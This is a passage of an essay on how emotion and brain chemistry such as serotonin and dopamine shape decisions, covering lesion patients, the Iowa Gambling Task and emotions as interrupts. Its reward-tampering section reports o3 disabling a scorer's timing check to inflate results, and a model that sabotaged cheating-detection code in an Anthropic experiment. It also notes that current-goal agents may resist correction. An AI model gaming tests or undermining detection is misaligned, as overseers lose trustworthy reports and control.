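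In the same review, Doya and colleagues propose more broadly that serotonin signals the time and resources available to an animal. An animal with little time should act fast, take risks and discount future rewards steeply, while one with plenty can explore, learn gradually and plan further ahead. Serotonin would then be a sensible way to adjust several settings to the animal's circumstances. They call this a conjecture and acknowledge that many observations don't fit it.

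An older rival theory holds that serotonin opposes dopamine and handles the prediction of punishment. Some evidence supports it, since activating serotonin neurons in the median raphe nucleus, a cluster near the dorsal raphe, makes mice behave more anxiously. But *Serotonin neurons in the dorsal raphe nucleus encode reward signals* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2016) reports recordings from mice in which sugar, food, sex and company quickly activated serotonin neurons, while electric shocks and bitter quinine didn't. Other laboratories have seen responses to punishment as well as reward, which encouraged a theory that serotonin signals surprise, whether good or bad. That theory has trouble too, because unexpected rewards produce a bigger response than expected ones, but the same isn't true of punishments.

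Harkin, Grossman and colleagues (2025), in *A prospective code for value in the serotonin system*, try to explain all these responses at once. The 2023 preprint of their *Nature* paper, *Serotonin predictively encodes value*, gives the reasoning in detail. They propose that serotonin neurons receive a signal *v* for the value of the animal's situation, the same quantity as V above. But these neurons adapt strongly, firing hard when their input jumps and then settling down. Their output is therefore roughly

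*v* + α × (rate of change of *v*),

where α sets how much the change counts. A cue for juice makes *v* jump, so the neurons burst. A puff of air in the face lowers *v*, but as the puff ends, *v* climbs back quickly, and this climb produces a burst as well. The neurons would thus respond to punishment mainly because it stops.

To test the theory, Harkin and colleagues reanalysed recordings from 37 serotonin neurons in mice whose chances of getting water kept changing. The neurons tended to fire more after a run of rewards. The effect was tiny, as the theory predicts. Five rewards in a row should change the firing rate by only about 0.05 spikes per second. The researchers report that their model usually fitted the data several times better than its closest competitor, but they had to write the equations for the competing theories themselves, so the size of that advantage depends on how fairly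 they did it.

| Account | What serotonin would track | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Patience | How much later rewards count | Stimulation has most effect when reward is likely and its timing uncertain |
| Opponent to dopamine | Expected punishment | Rewards, and cues for them, activate the neurons |
| Surprise | Any departure from what the animal expected | Unexpected punishments get no stronger response than expected ones |
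| Prospective value | Expected future reward, plus how fast it is changing | The recordings don't show how the rest of the brain uses the signal |

The last row matters most for choice. Harkin and colleagues describe what serotonin neurons do, but leave the question of how serotonin affects decisions to later work. The mathematical likeness also doesn't mean that brains and learning programs are interchangeable. Richard Naud, the senior researcher, told McFadden in *uOttawa-led research team deciphering what serotonin is saying inside our brains* that the findings suggest the opposite to him. He pointed out that disturbing the reward signals in a machine has many effects that the same disturbance in a brain doesn't have.

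### Unfair offers and runaway trolleys

In *Serotonin modulates behavioral reactions to unfairness*, Crockett, Clark and colleagues (2008) tested how serotonin affects human decisions by temporarily lowering it in 20 healthy volunteers. The researchers used a procedure that deprives the brain of tryptophan, the amino acid from which the body makes serotonin. The same volunteers received a placebo on another day, and neither they nor the experimenters knew which day was which.

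The volunteers then played the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects the proposal. If she rejects it, neither player gets anything. A responder who cared only about her own winnings in that round would accept any offer above zero, but people often reject offers below about 30% of the total.

The offers in this experiment were 45%, 30% or 20% of the stake. Cressey reports in *Brain chemical serotonin helps us tolerate foul play* that people rejected about 65% of the lowest offers after the placebo and more than 80% after tryptophan depletion. The effect of depletion depended on how fair the offer was (F = 6.891, p = 0.003), not on how much money was at stake, and appeared only with unfair offers. Depletion didn't change people's reported mood, what they considered a fair offer, or their performance on a standard test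 of holding back a response. So bad temper and poor self-control don't explain the result well.

Siegel and Crockett (2013), in *How serotonin shapes moral judgment and behavior*, suggest that serotonin changes how much people value what happens to others. In a simplified model of how this could work, a responder's utility is her own money plus *w* times the other player's money, where a negative *w* means she would like him to have less. If he offers her $2 out of $10, accepting gives her 2 + 8*w* and rejecting gives her 0, so she rejects when *w* is below −0.25. She would reject an offer of $4.50 only if *w* were below about −0.82. If serotonin depletion moved her *w* from −0.2 to −0.4, she would start rejecting the $2 but still accept the $4.50. She would be maximising her new utility function just as well as she had maximised the old one.

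Perhaps low serotonin makes retaliation more rewarding. Brain scans that Siegel and Crockett review offer some support for this idea. After serotonin depletion, people showed more activity in the dorsal striatum, a region involved in pursuing rewards, when they rejected unfair offers. Those with the biggest increases in activity also had the biggest increases in rejection.

A second experiment raised serotonin instead. In *Serotonin selectively influences moral judgment and behavior through effects on harm aversion*, Crockett, Clark and colleagues (2010) gave volunteers citalopram, an antidepressant that keeps serotonin active for longer, and on other occasions a placebo or atomoxetine, a drug that acts on noradrenaline. NEJM Clinician puts the number of volunteers at 24. They rejected fewer unfair offers on citalopram than on either alternative. They were also less willing to approve of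 harming one person to save several, but only when the harm was direct and emotionally vivid, as when the only way to stop a runaway trolley from killing five workers is to push a large man off a footbridge into its path. Siegel and Crockett report that nearly all of this effect on moral judgment came from people who scored high on a test of empathy, but that detail needs caution because dividing 24 people by their scores leaves two very small groups.

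A utilitarian, who thinks we should save as many lives as possible, might say that citalopram distracted these people from the right answer. Someone who thinks it wrong to use one man to save others would say that the volunteers on citalopram saw the matter more clearly. *Normal Human Variation* recounts that the philosopher John Harris, who doubts that drugs could or should improve our moral decisions, has returned to this result in several papers. Serotonin also influenced the volunteers on placebo, who had ordinary amounts of it, and calling those amounts neutral assumes that the ordinary judgment is correct.

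Not every attempt to shift behaviour in this way has worked. *Tryptophan supplementation and the response to unfairness in healthy volunteers* (Cerit, Schuur and colleagues, 2015) reports an experiment in which 47 people took extra tryptophan or a placebo for six days. The supplement had no significant effect on the ultimatum game, and the trend was opposite to the one expected. But *Acute tryptophan depletion in healthy subjects increases preferences for negative reciprocity* (Bengart, Gruendler and Vogt, 2021) found that depletion made people more inclined to meet expected aggression with aggression in a different game. Serotonin probably does influence social choices, but the experiments are small and the direction of the effect may depend on the dose, the duration and the person.

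One study, *Serotonin and Social Norms*, does seem to show self-defeating choice. Players harvested points from a shared resource that could run out. Eight of the 16 players with depleted serotonin exhausted the resource, against two of the 16 in the comparison group (p = .022). The depleted players also finished with fewer points themselves. If they wanted points, having too little serotonin led them to choose badly by their own standards.

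### A machine with a bad setting

In a 2018 interview with the magazine *Science*, the neuroscientist Zachary Mainen suggested that an AI might become depressed. He accepted that serotonin could be just a quirk of biology. But if it helps solve a problem that any intelligent system faces, machines may need an equivalent, which could go wrong in them as serotonin does in people. Mainen favoured the surprise account, on which serotonin helps an animal let go of outdated expectations when its surroundings change. A machine with too little of the equivalent might keep its outdated expectations.

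A program with no serotonin can get stuck doing nothing, even when every choice it makes is the best one by its own estimates. For example, a program might be able to press either of two levers or do nothing. After a bad run, it estimates that each lever is worth −1 and doing nothing is worth 0. If its choices have very little randomness, it stops pressing. It then gets no new prediction errors from the levers, so its estimates for them stay at −1 long after both have started giving rewards.

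Calling this depression goes well beyond the evidence, since people with depression usually feel terrible and the program in the example need not feel anything. Harkin and colleagues' results also count against the simple form of the surprise account. Still, the lever problem doesn't depend on any theory of serotonin. It can arise in any learner that must decide how much to explore, with or without brain chemicals. An ideal reasoning agent would avoid it by working out the chance that the levers had changed and the value of checking. A bounded agent has to use a rule that takes less computation, and that rule may be badly tuned.

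### Addiction and reward tampering

Addiction is the best support for the view that brain chemicals lead people to make bad choices. Schultz and colleagues note that cocaine and amphetamine are addictive partly because they prolong the effect of dopamine on other neurons. They also describe rats that could press a bar to stimulate their brains through an electrode and often chose this over food and sex.

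In 2004, the neuroscientist David Redish turned this into a theory of how addiction corrupts learning. With juice, the prediction error shrinks to zero as the animal comes to expect the reward. Redish proposed that a drug adds a boost to δ that no expectation can cancel. If the boost is 2 and the learning rate is 0.1, every dose raises the estimated value of taking the drug by at least 0.2, however high it already is. After enough doses, that value exceeds the value of food, work and family. The theory implies that cocaine shouldn't produce blocking, because it would always count as a surprise. When other researchers tested this on rats in 2007, they found blocking, so the simplest version of the theory is probably wrong. But the broader idea that drugs interfere with a learning signal remains influential.

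In Redish's account, a chemical can mislead an agent because dopamine normally carries useful information. If dopamine were noise, hijacking it would do much less damage. Any agent that learns from a reward signal has the same weakness. AI researchers call it reward tampering when a system interferes with the process that produces its reward instead of doing the task the reward was meant to encourage.

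Whether an agent has reason to tamper with its reward signal depends on its goal. Imagine a robot that gets one point for every clean room its camera records. It can clean ten rooms for 10 points, or tape a photograph of a clean room over the lens and collect 100. If its goal is to maximise the points it will receive, it should tape the lens. But if its goal is clean rooms, and it judges each possible future by that current goal, cleaning ten rooms scores 10 and taping the lens scores 0, whatever the counter would show. It then has no reason to tamper. Similarly, a woman can refuse heroin because she judges a future on the drug by what she cares about today, even if she fully believes that she would want nothing else once she had taken it.

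Tom Everitt and colleagues at DeepMind analysed this second design in a 2021 paper on reward tampering, calling it "current-RF optimization" (RF means reward function). One drawback is that an agent that judges every future by its present goals may resist its designers' attempts to correct them. Another is that if the agent's goal is "whatever the camera records", the two robots no longer differ.

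The systems people train in practice don't fit neatly into either class. Training with rewards strengthens whatever behaviour earned them, which needn't produce a system that pursues reward for its own sake. A robot that never covers its lens won't learn to do so, but if it covers the lens once by accident, the prediction error is enormous and it may well do it again.

Language models have had many chances to discover such tricks. In June 2025, METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems, reported that OpenAI's o3 model had cheated in about 30% of its runs on one set of research engineering tasks, but in less than 1% on a wider set. METR thought this was probably because the model could see how the scoring worked in the first set. In one case, when asked to make a program run faster, o3 searched the scoring system for the correct answer, returned it, and disabled the mechanism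 needed to time the program accurately. Ignorance doesn't explain this, because when METR asked o3 ten times whether a plan of this kind matched what the user wanted, it answered no every time.

This is tampering, in that o3 interfered with the scorer, but it doesn't establish which robot o3 resembles. The model may have been pursuing a high score, or repeating habits that had earned one in training. In an experiment published in November 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tests and then trained it on coding tasks where the tricks worked. The model learned to cheat. It also started to misbehave in ways that the training hadn't rewarded, and in 12% of trials it tried to sabotage code intended to help detect cheating. When the researchers changed the training instructions to say that cheating was acceptable,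 the model still cheated, but most of the other misbehaviour disappeared. A model that was only pursuing a high score should have turned out much the same in both cases, because the tricks earned the same reward.

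## How people decide when brain damage blunts emotion

The drug experiments changed healthy people's brain chemistry for hours or days, but brain damage can blunt a person's emotions permanently. Many people with this kind of damage make disastrous decisions. If emotion mainly clouded judgment, some people should make better decisions after the damage than before. Writers cite these disastrous decisions more often than any other evidence against the popular claim.

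The most famous of these people is Elliot, whom the neurologist Antonio Damasio described in his 1994 book *Descartes' Error*. Elliot had a family and a good job until he developed a brain tumour. The tumour and the operation to remove it destroyed both sides of his ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area at the front of the brain above the eye sockets. Dunn, Dalgleish and Lawrence (2005), in *The somatic marker hypothesis*, report that he could no longer plan for the future and tended to choose unsuitable friends, business partners and activities. Yet he did well on tests of memory, attention and flexible thinking, and he still knew how people are supposed to behave. In later tests, he and similar patients had trouble expressing emotion and experiencing feelings.

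Damasio writes that Elliot could spend an afternoon at work deciding how to sort a set of documents. During one test, Elliot thought of many sensible ways to handle an awkward social situation, then said he still wouldn't know what to do. Damasio suspected that the loss of feeling had caused the bad decisions. Elliot's case alone can't establish that, since the injury could have caused both problems separately.

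### Somatic markers

Damasio's explanation is the somatic marker hypothesis ("somatic" means "of the body"). Suppose a woman is wondering whether to go into business with a charming man who reminds her of a partner who once cheated her. According to the hypothesis, her decision goes roughly like this:

1. She imagines an option, such as signing the contract.
2. Her ventromedial prefrontal cortex connects the option with how similar situations turned out and triggers a matching bodily state, perhaps a tight stomach. Her body may really change, or her brain may just simulate the change, which is faster.
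3. Her brain registers this state as a mark against the option. She may notice it as a gut feeling, or it may influence her without her noticing.
4. Options with bad marks drop out early, and promising ones get more of her attention.
5. She weighs the costs and benefits of the options that remain.

Elliot's injury would have disrupted the second step. He could still weigh costs and benefits, but he had to do it for every option, without a sense of which were worth considering. Dunn and colleagues explain that, in uncertain situations, the hypothesis predicts either extreme procrastination or choices that other people would reject at once, and Elliot showed both.

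Damasio claims that human reasoning about complicated personal matters depends on emotional signals to work properly. This doesn't mean that people should follow their hearts. They still reason carefully in the last step, and a marker can be wrong, as it would be if the charming man were honest.

### Four decks of cards

In 1994, Antoine Bechara, Damasio and colleagues at the University of Iowa published a card game designed to reproduce Elliot's problem in the laboratory. In the game, which other researchers call the Iowa Gambling Task, a player starts with a $2,000 loan of play money and tries to win as much as possible by turning over cards one at a time from any of four decks. The experimenters tell the player that some decks are worse than others. They don't say which decks are worse or that the game will end after 100 cards.

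Every card pays something, and some also carry a penalty. A table in *Is deck C an advantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?* sets out the first ten cards of each deck, which come to this:

| Deck | Payment on every card | Penalties in the first ten cards | Total for ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | $150, $300, $200, $250 and $350 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | $1,250, once | −$250 |
| C | $50 | $50, five times | +$250 |
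| D | $50 | $250, once | +$250 |

Decks A and B lose an average of $25 a card, while C and D gain $25. In the 1994 experiment, 44 healthy people gradually moved towards C and D. Six patients whose damage included the ventromedial prefrontal cortex kept preferring A and B. Elliot played several times and never learned, whereas healthy people improved with practice.

The Iowa researchers then measured the electrical conductance of players' skin, which rises when a person sweats slightly. Healthy players began to show a larger response before choosing from a bad deck than before choosing from a good one. The patients responded after wins and losses but didn't develop this response before choosing.

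In an experiment published in 1997, the researchers interrupted ten healthy people and six patients during the game to ask what they thought was going on. They reported that healthy players began to favour the good decks, and to sweat before choosing from the bad ones, before they could say which decks were which. Three of the ten healthy players never worked out the game but did well anyway. Three of the six patients worked it out and still chose badly. The researchers concluded that unconscious bodily signals guide good decisions before conscious knowledge does.

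### What the players knew

The 1997 questions were very open. Players had to tell the experimenter all they knew about the game and how they felt about it. Someone with a half-formed suspicion about deck B might easily have kept it to herself. Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, gave 20 students a much more specific questionnaire at the same points in the game. The students rated each deck, named the one they would pick if they had to stick with it, and estimated its payments and penalties. Maia and McClelland used these estimates to calculate what each student should expect from a deck:

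expected result per card = payment − (penalties in ten cards ÷ 10) × average penalty.

A student who understood deck A perfectly would say that each card pays $100 and that five in ten also carry a penalty averaging $250. The average is therefore a loss of $25 per card (100 − 0.5 × 250 = −25).

Each time Maia and McClelland asked, most of the students could identify a deck that had given them good results so far, and they did this more reliably than they chose such a deck. Nearly all those who were choosing well could also give figures that justified their choices. The questionnaire doesn't seem to have taught them which decks to choose, because another 20 students who were asked the original questions performed about as well overall. Maia and McClelland also point out that the 1997 evidence that people chose well without even a hunch hadn't reached statistical significance.

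They don't claim to have ruled out unconscious influences. A student might have chosen a deck for some other reason and worked out her estimates only when asked for them. But if players know which decks are good by the time they start choosing them, that knowledge may cause their sweating, and no unconscious marker is needed to explain their success.

Bechara, Damasio and colleagues defended their theory in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis* (2005). As Dunn and colleagues summarise the reply, its essential claim was that emotional signals help people think, whether or not the signals are conscious. The Iowa group also argued that Maia and McClelland couldn't explain why people who know the right answer sometimes fail to act on it. This is a fair challenge, because some patients identified the bad decks and still kept choosing them.

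Maia and McClelland had already offered another explanation for those patients' choices, which was that they have trouble changing a learned preference. Deck B pays $100 per card until its first enormous penalty, so players have good reason to like it at first and must change their habit later. In a 1994 experiment they describe, people with damage to the underside of the frontal lobes learned to touch one pattern on a screen and avoid another. When the experimenters swapped the patterns, these patients could report the change but kept touching the wrong one. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah later rearranged the cards in the Iowa game so that the bad decks no longer looked good at the start. Patients with ventromedial damage then did about as well overall as healthy people.

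That result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the patients needed emotional signals to tell good decks from bad. It also undermines the Iowa group's description of the patients' condition as "myopia for the future". Maia and McClelland point out that a penalty arrives on the same card as the payment, so even a player who cared only about the next card would do best to choose C or D.

### Does the body matter?

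Dunn and colleagues list further problems with the evidence from sweating. In one altered version of the game, the good decks had the larger wins and losses. People still preferred the good decks, but now they sweated more before choosing from them. Perhaps sweating reflects how much is at stake rather than whether an option is bad. In another version, played by 96 students, only the most successful third showed the expected difference in sweating between decks, although the middle third also learned the game.

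If signals from the body guide choices, people who receive fewer of them should choose worse. But six patients with pure autonomic failure, a disease of the nerves that control sweating and heart rate, did better at the game than healthy people. Patients with spinal cord injuries low in the neck did as well as healthy people. Defenders of the hypothesis can reply that these patients still received signals from their faces or hormones, or that their brains simulated the missing ones. Dunn and colleagues worry that such replies make the hypothesis almost impossible to disprove. They call it elegant but conclude that it needs more evidence to remain tenable.

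Playing the game well doesn't require a body either. A program could take ten cards from each deck, calculate each deck's average result, and then take cards only from the two best decks. Its gains and losses on the first 40 cards would cancel out. If the decks kept the same averages, the other 60 would bring in an average of $25 each, so the program would finish with $3,500. Someone would have to give it the aim of winning money, and it would be useless at choosing a business partner. But it would beat Elliot at the game, and a patient who has worked out which decks are best already has all the information the program uses.

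### The same patients as investors

Damasio knew that a lack of emotion could be useful. He describes another patient with ventromedial damage who drove to the laboratory on an icy road. Other drivers panicked, braked and skidded, but the patient remembered what to do on ice and drove calmly across it. The next day, Damasio offered him two dates for his next appointment. The man spent most of a half-hour listing reasons for and against each one, and when Damasio told him to take the later date, he agreed immediately.

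In 2005, a team that included Damasio, Bechara and the economist George Loewenstein, whose theory of visceral factors came up earlier, tested whether such patients could make better decisions than healthy people. Shiv, Loewenstein and colleagues, in *Investment Behavior and the Negative Side of Emotion*, gave each participant $20 of play money and 20 rounds in which to use it. The participants would receive a gift certificate for whatever they had at the end. In each round they could keep a dollar or stake it on the toss of a coin. Heads lost the dollar and tails paid $2.50. The stake was therefore worth

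0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × $2.50 = $1.25,

or 25 cents more than keeping the dollar. Someone who invested every time had only about a 13% chance of finishing with less than $20.

The researchers compared 15 patients with damage in areas involved in emotion, 7 patients with damage elsewhere in the frontal lobes, and 19 healthy people. In the first group, eight patients had damage in the orbitofrontal cortex, which overlaps the area Elliot lost. Four had damage in the insula or nearby areas that represent the body, and three had damage in the amygdala, which is important for fear.

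| | Emotion-area patients | Healthy people | Other patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds invested | 83.7% | 57.6% | 60.7% |
| Rounds invested after losing a bet | 85.2% | 40.5% | 37.1% |
| Rounds invested after winning a bet | 84.0% | 61.7% | 75.0% |
| Average amount at the end | $25.70 | $22.80 | $20.07 |
| Amount to expect from their investing rate | $24.19 | $22.88 | $23.04 |

The last row shows each group's expected earnings, calculated from its investing rate as $20 plus 25 cents for each round in which the average member invested. It suggests that some of the difference in earnings was luck. The patients with damage in emotion areas earned more than expected, while the other patients earned much less. The first group's decisions gave them an advantage of about $1.31 over healthy people, but they actually finished $2.90 ahead.

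A person who dislikes risk can coherently turn down a favourable bet, so the figures for decisions after wins and losses are better evidence of distraction. Healthy people invested in 61.7% of rounds after winning a bet and only 40.5% after losing one. The coin tosses were fair and took place in front of them, so the last toss was no evidence about the next, and losing a dollar hardly changes what a dollar is worth. It's also difficult to attribute the drop to cautious people losing more often, because chance decided which bets won. The drop looks like a real distraction, and the patients with damage in emotion areas didn't show it.

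Their success still depended on the bet being favorable. If tails had paid only $1.50, each investment would have lost 25 cents on average. Had everyone invested as often as before, the patients with damage in emotion areas would have ended with about $15.81, and the healthy people with $17.12. Clark, Bechara and colleagues (2008), in *Differential effects of insular and ventromedial prefrontal cortex lesions on risky decision-making*, found a similar problem in a betting game with stated odds. Patients with ventromedial damage bet more than healthy people whatever the odds of winning. Patients with damage to the insula didn't adjust their bets to the odds, scored fewer points and went bankrupt more often. The insula patients could judge the probabilities as well as anyone, but they took too little account of them when deciding how much to risk.

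All the patients with damage in emotion areas whom Shiv and colleagues tested had previously done badly at the Iowa Gambling Task. The researchers suggest that emotion might help when the odds are unknown and hinder when they are known, though Clark and colleagues' results suggest that this isn't the whole explanation. A simpler possibility is that some of these patients are less put off by the prospect of losing, which would help them whenever boldness pays, on ice or with a favourable coin, and harm them everywhere else. Shiv warned against envying them, telling Stanford GSB (2005), the business school where he worked, that people with such damage typically lose their jobs and their friends.

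### Inconsistent preferences

A person can take risks and still have consistent preferences, so neither game can show whether patients like Elliot have stable preferences. In 2007, Fellows and Farah tested this without gambling by showing people pairs of things, such as foods, and asking which they preferred. People with ventromedial damage contradicted themselves more than healthy people did, for example by preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. People whose frontal damage spared that area performed normally. The blog post *Prefrontal decision making* quotes Fellows and Farah's conclusion that the area is necessary for decisions under certainty as well as uncertainty.

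In 2011, Nathalie Camille, Fellows and colleagues tested whether a single ranking could explain similar patients' choices at different prices, as the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) requires. People with ventromedial damage violated the axiom more often than people without such damage. So to some extent they fail the standard that decision theorists count as the minimum for rational choice, which unusual tastes or a liking for risk alone wouldn't explain.

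This needn't mean that the patients have no preferences. Suppose someone really does rank three foods in the order A, B, C, but in any comparison has a probability *e* of picking the wrong one. Her three choices can form a circle in two ways. Either she gets only the comparison between A and C wrong, or she gets that one right and both of the others wrong. The chance of a circle is therefore

*e*(1 − *e*)² + *e*²(1 − *e*) = *e*(1 − *e*).

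She contradicts herself in about 5% of such sets of three if 5% of her comparisons are wrong, and in 16% if 20% are wrong. Unreliable comparisons could therefore make a person with a consistent ranking look incoherent. Henri-Bhargava, Simioni and Fellows (2012), in *Ventromedial frontal lobe damage disrupts the accuracy, but not the speed*, found that patients' preference judgments were less accurate than other people's but no slower. This fits the explanation, and it means Elliot's endless deliberation isn't an inevitable result of the damage.

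These three studies are the best evidence for the view that coherent choice depends on emotion, because they test ordinary preferences directly. But none of them shows that the patients became inconsistent because they felt less. The damaged area also appears to help people compare how much they value things, and losing that ability could explain the inconsistency. In the bar experiments, very drunk people stayed about as coherent as sober ones. Even nematode worms passed a GARP test on average, so coherence can't require anything as elaborate as human emotional life.

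### When nothing starts

Elliot could produce plenty of options but chose badly among them. Some people with damage to the basal ganglia produce almost none unless somebody prompts them. The basal ganglia are clusters of neurons deep in the brain that help turn motivation into action. Laplane and Dubois (2001), in *Auto-Activation Deficit*, describe a loss of spontaneous activity in what these patients do, think and feel. Outside stimulation can completely reverse the loss for a time, but when left alone, patients typically feel that their minds are empty.

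*Pure psychic akinesia with bilateral lesions of basal ganglia* (Laplane, Baulac and colleagues, 1984) describes three such patients, all of whom had recovered from a brain disease caused by poisoning. They had normal intelligence and little or no difficulty moving. They did hardly anything of their own accord, though two of them had repetitive habits that looked like compulsions.

Such a person seems to support Durrani's suspicion that logic alone would never move a soldier. He can reason, but reasoning doesn't move him to act. He may have lost his goals because he lost his emotions, and one case fits this explanation well. A 26-year-old kitchen worker developed the syndrome after a heroin overdose stopped his circulation. He told doctors that his mind was completely empty and that he had no emotional reactions. Between 15 months and three years after the overdose, his scores for emotional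 indifference and lack of drive both improved by about 75%. He began choosing films and going shopping. He still had great difficulty planning anything complicated, so his drive had returned along with his emotions, without much improvement in his reasoning.

In *Disconnecting force from money*, researchers asked people with auto-activation deficit to squeeze a handgrip, either to produce a particular level of force or to win different sums of money depending on how hard they squeezed. The patients followed instructions about as well as a comparison group with Parkinson's disease, and their skin responded to the money in much the same way. But unlike the Parkinson's patients, they didn't squeeze harder for larger sums. If the skin response is a fair measure of emotion, the prospect of money still affected them, but that reaction didn't lead to more effort.

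So auto-activation deficit suggests that an emotional reaction to a reward isn't enough to make a person pursue it. It is poor evidence that goals disappear when feelings do. The review *Apathy and the functional anatomy of the prefrontal cortex-basal ganglia circuits* treats the syndrome as the most severe form of apathy and distinguishes it from the apathy of people who can't work out a plan. In humans, at least, the ability to work out what to do and the ability to start doing it can fail separately.

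### From injured brains to other agents

No brain injury removes only emotion. Schneider and Koenigs (2017) review research on patients with ventromedial damage and list problems with valuing options, imagining the future, considering what might have been, recognising other people's emotions, empathy, moral judgment and memory. Any of these problems could ruin a marriage or a business. A man who can't vividly imagine being bankrupt may invest recklessly even if bankruptcy would make him as miserable as anyone else.

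People can also make bad decisions when their emotions are largely intact. Dunn and colleagues describe a patient, RMB, who did badly at the Iowa Gambling Task after damage to the left side of his frontal lobes, although his feelings and bodily responses to emotional pictures were largely normal. One patient can't overturn a theory, particularly when his injury differed from Elliot's, but his case suggests that poor performance on the task isn't enough to show that someone lacks emotion.

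Even an injury that impaired only emotion would reveal little about agents in general. A petrol engine stops without its spark plugs, but a diesel engine runs without any. An adult who loses his ventromedial cortex loses a part that the rest of his brain has relied on for decades. His difficulties are evidence of how human brains assign value to things, but they don't show whether another kind of agent could do it differently. In the card game, a simple average of past results would be enough to value the options.

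The lesion studies are stronger evidence against a different idea, that people would reason better without their emotions. The investors with brain damage come closest to supporting that idea, but their game rewarded boldness in every round. Elliot kept the abilities that intelligence tests measure and still couldn't manage his life, so those abilities aren't enough for good decisions. An ideal reasoning agent would also need a reliable way to value its options and act on the result, and lesion studies can't settle whether that requires feeling anything.

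## The work emotions do and whether an ideal agent needs it done

Elliot kept his intelligence after his injury but couldn't decide how to sort his documents, so emotion, or something else the injury removed, presumably does useful work in people. Researchers have suggested at least four jobs for emotion. It might interrupt a task when something urgent happens, limit what a person considers, help a person judge a situation before the outcome is known, or make threats and promises believable. Even if all four suggestions are right about humans, an agent with unlimited time and computation might not need these jobs done, and an agent with limited resources might do them some other way.

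### Interrupting a task

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, gave the classic account of emotion as an interruption. His *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition* (1967) treats the mind as a processor that can do only a few things at a time. It can still serve many needs by taking them in turn, starting the next task when it finishes one or gives up on it after too long or too many failures. This works if needs arise well before they become pressing, as when a woman gets hungry long before she starves, but not if a car swerves towards her while she is planning dinner.

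Simon concluded that the mind also needs a mechanism that watches for urgent conditions during the main task and can interrupt it. He identified this mechanism with emotion. It responds to sudden events such as loud noises, to bodily needs, and to anxious thoughts that memory brings up. Robots can have similar needs. *Artificial Emotion* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a survey of emotion-like states in AI, describes robots that move less, and more cautiously, as their batteries run down, since a flat battery would stop them from finishing their tasks. Their programmers hadn't labelled this behaviour as anxiety.

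Simon thinks interruptions usually help. A trained soldier who hears an aircraft approaching drops what he is doing and carries out a long and sensible sequence of actions. They do harm when the stimulus is so intense and persistent that it keeps interrupting the response to it, as when a man is too frightened to finish dialling for an ambulance. Practice makes interruptions rarer, so an experienced cyclist can hold a conversation that a novice would keep breaking off to attend to the road.

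Aapo Hyvärinen, a computer scientist, suggests in *Emotions and desires as interrupts* that an agent with complete knowledge and unlimited computing power might need no emotions. The ideal reasoning agent has the computing power but not the knowledge, so a car could still surprise it. But it could work out its best plan afresh at every moment, using any new evidence, without having to shift its attention. A bounded agent needs interrupts because it has to take its attention off one thing to deal with another.

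A bounded agent may need to be interruptible without needing emotions. Pressing a key on a laptop sends a signal that makes the processor stop and deal with the key, but nobody thinks the laptop has emotions. Simon himself set aside bodily arousal and feelings, which he took to be further effects of the interruption.

In *Why robots will have emotions*, Sloman and Croucher (1981) argue that emotions come from interactions between motives, beliefs and perceptions, as when the violation of one motive disturbs processes that other motives have started. Sloman (1990) restates the argument in *Emotions*, a message to an online discussion group, saying that agents with limited resources and many changing motives need mechanisms that can "incidentally" generate emotional states. On this view, emotion may be a side effect of good design, as traffic jams are of roads, and need not do any useful work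 itself. Sloman thought that feeling an emotion would require extra machinery for self-monitoring, and that nausea would require a body or a simulation of one. But he saw no reason why a more or less disembodied intelligence couldn't be excited about a mathematical discovery and disappointed when it fell through.

Anyone who designs an interrupt must also decide how sensitive to make it. Suppose that running away from nothing does 1 unit of harm and ignoring a real danger does 99. If the probability of danger is *p*, the average harm is (1 − *p*) × 1 from running and *p* × 99 from staying, so the agent should run whenever *p* is above 1%. Near that threshold, about 99 alarms in 100 are false, so the agent would look overly anxious even though its alarm was set correctly.

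If running away also meant abandoning a meal, for a total loss of 33 units, the threshold would rise to 25%. Hyvärinen concludes that no alarm can be best for everyone in every situation, because the losses differ. Human alarms suit a world that most people no longer live in. People tend to fear snakes and spiders more than cars, although cars are far more dangerous in a modern city.

### The frame problem

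The second job is to limit what an agent thinks about. The philosopher Ronald de Sousa argued that emotions do this for people. He offered this as an answer to the frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes had described in 1969 as a difficulty in logic. If a robot paints a box red, the box stays where it was, but a purely logical description of the robot's world doesn't imply this unless it includes a rule that painting a thing doesn't move it. A description with 100 actions and 1,000 facts could need nearly 100,000 such rules.

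Philosophers broadened this into the question of how any reasoner can tell what is relevant without first examining everything. Daniel Dennett illustrated it in 1984 with a story about a robot that has to rescue its spare battery from a room containing a time bomb. The robot pulls out the wagon holding the battery, but the bomb is on the wagon too, and it goes off. The designers build a second robot that works out the consequences of its actions, but the bomb goes off just after it proves that moving the wagon won't change the color of the walls. A third robot sorts consequences by relevance, and it is still listing irrelevant ones when the bomb goes off.

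De Sousa answered that emotions control salience, or what stands out. A frightened person doesn't need to dismiss the color of the walls, because she never considers it. This is a plausible description of fear, but it doesn't explain how the bomb gets picked out as dangerous, which must happen before fear can make it stand out. In people, this ability presumably comes mostly from evolution and experience. Today's language models also pick out relevant facts fairly well, because training has shaped what they respond to, and their designers didn't have to build in fear first.

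Lisetti and Gmytrasiewicz (2002), in *Can a Rational Agent Afford to Be Affectless?*, express the idea mathematically. They describe a decision by the agent's beliefs about the present state of the world, the actions available to it, its predictions of what each action would lead to, and its utility function. Finding the best action can take an enormous amount of computation, especially when the agent must also consider what other agents know. They model an emotion as a change to one or more of the four components. Anxiety might limit the agent to considering threatening possibilities, and anger might limit it to aggressive actions. Panic shortens how far ahead the agent plans. An agent in a hurry might treat the most likely result of an action as the only possible one.

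Emotions can greatly reduce the number of possibilities an agent has to consider. Suppose an agent plans three steps ahead and has 20 possible actions at each step, each with 50 possible results. It has (20 × 50)³, or a billion, sequences to consider. If an emotion narrows the options at each step to 4 actions with 5 results each, only 8,000 sequences are left.

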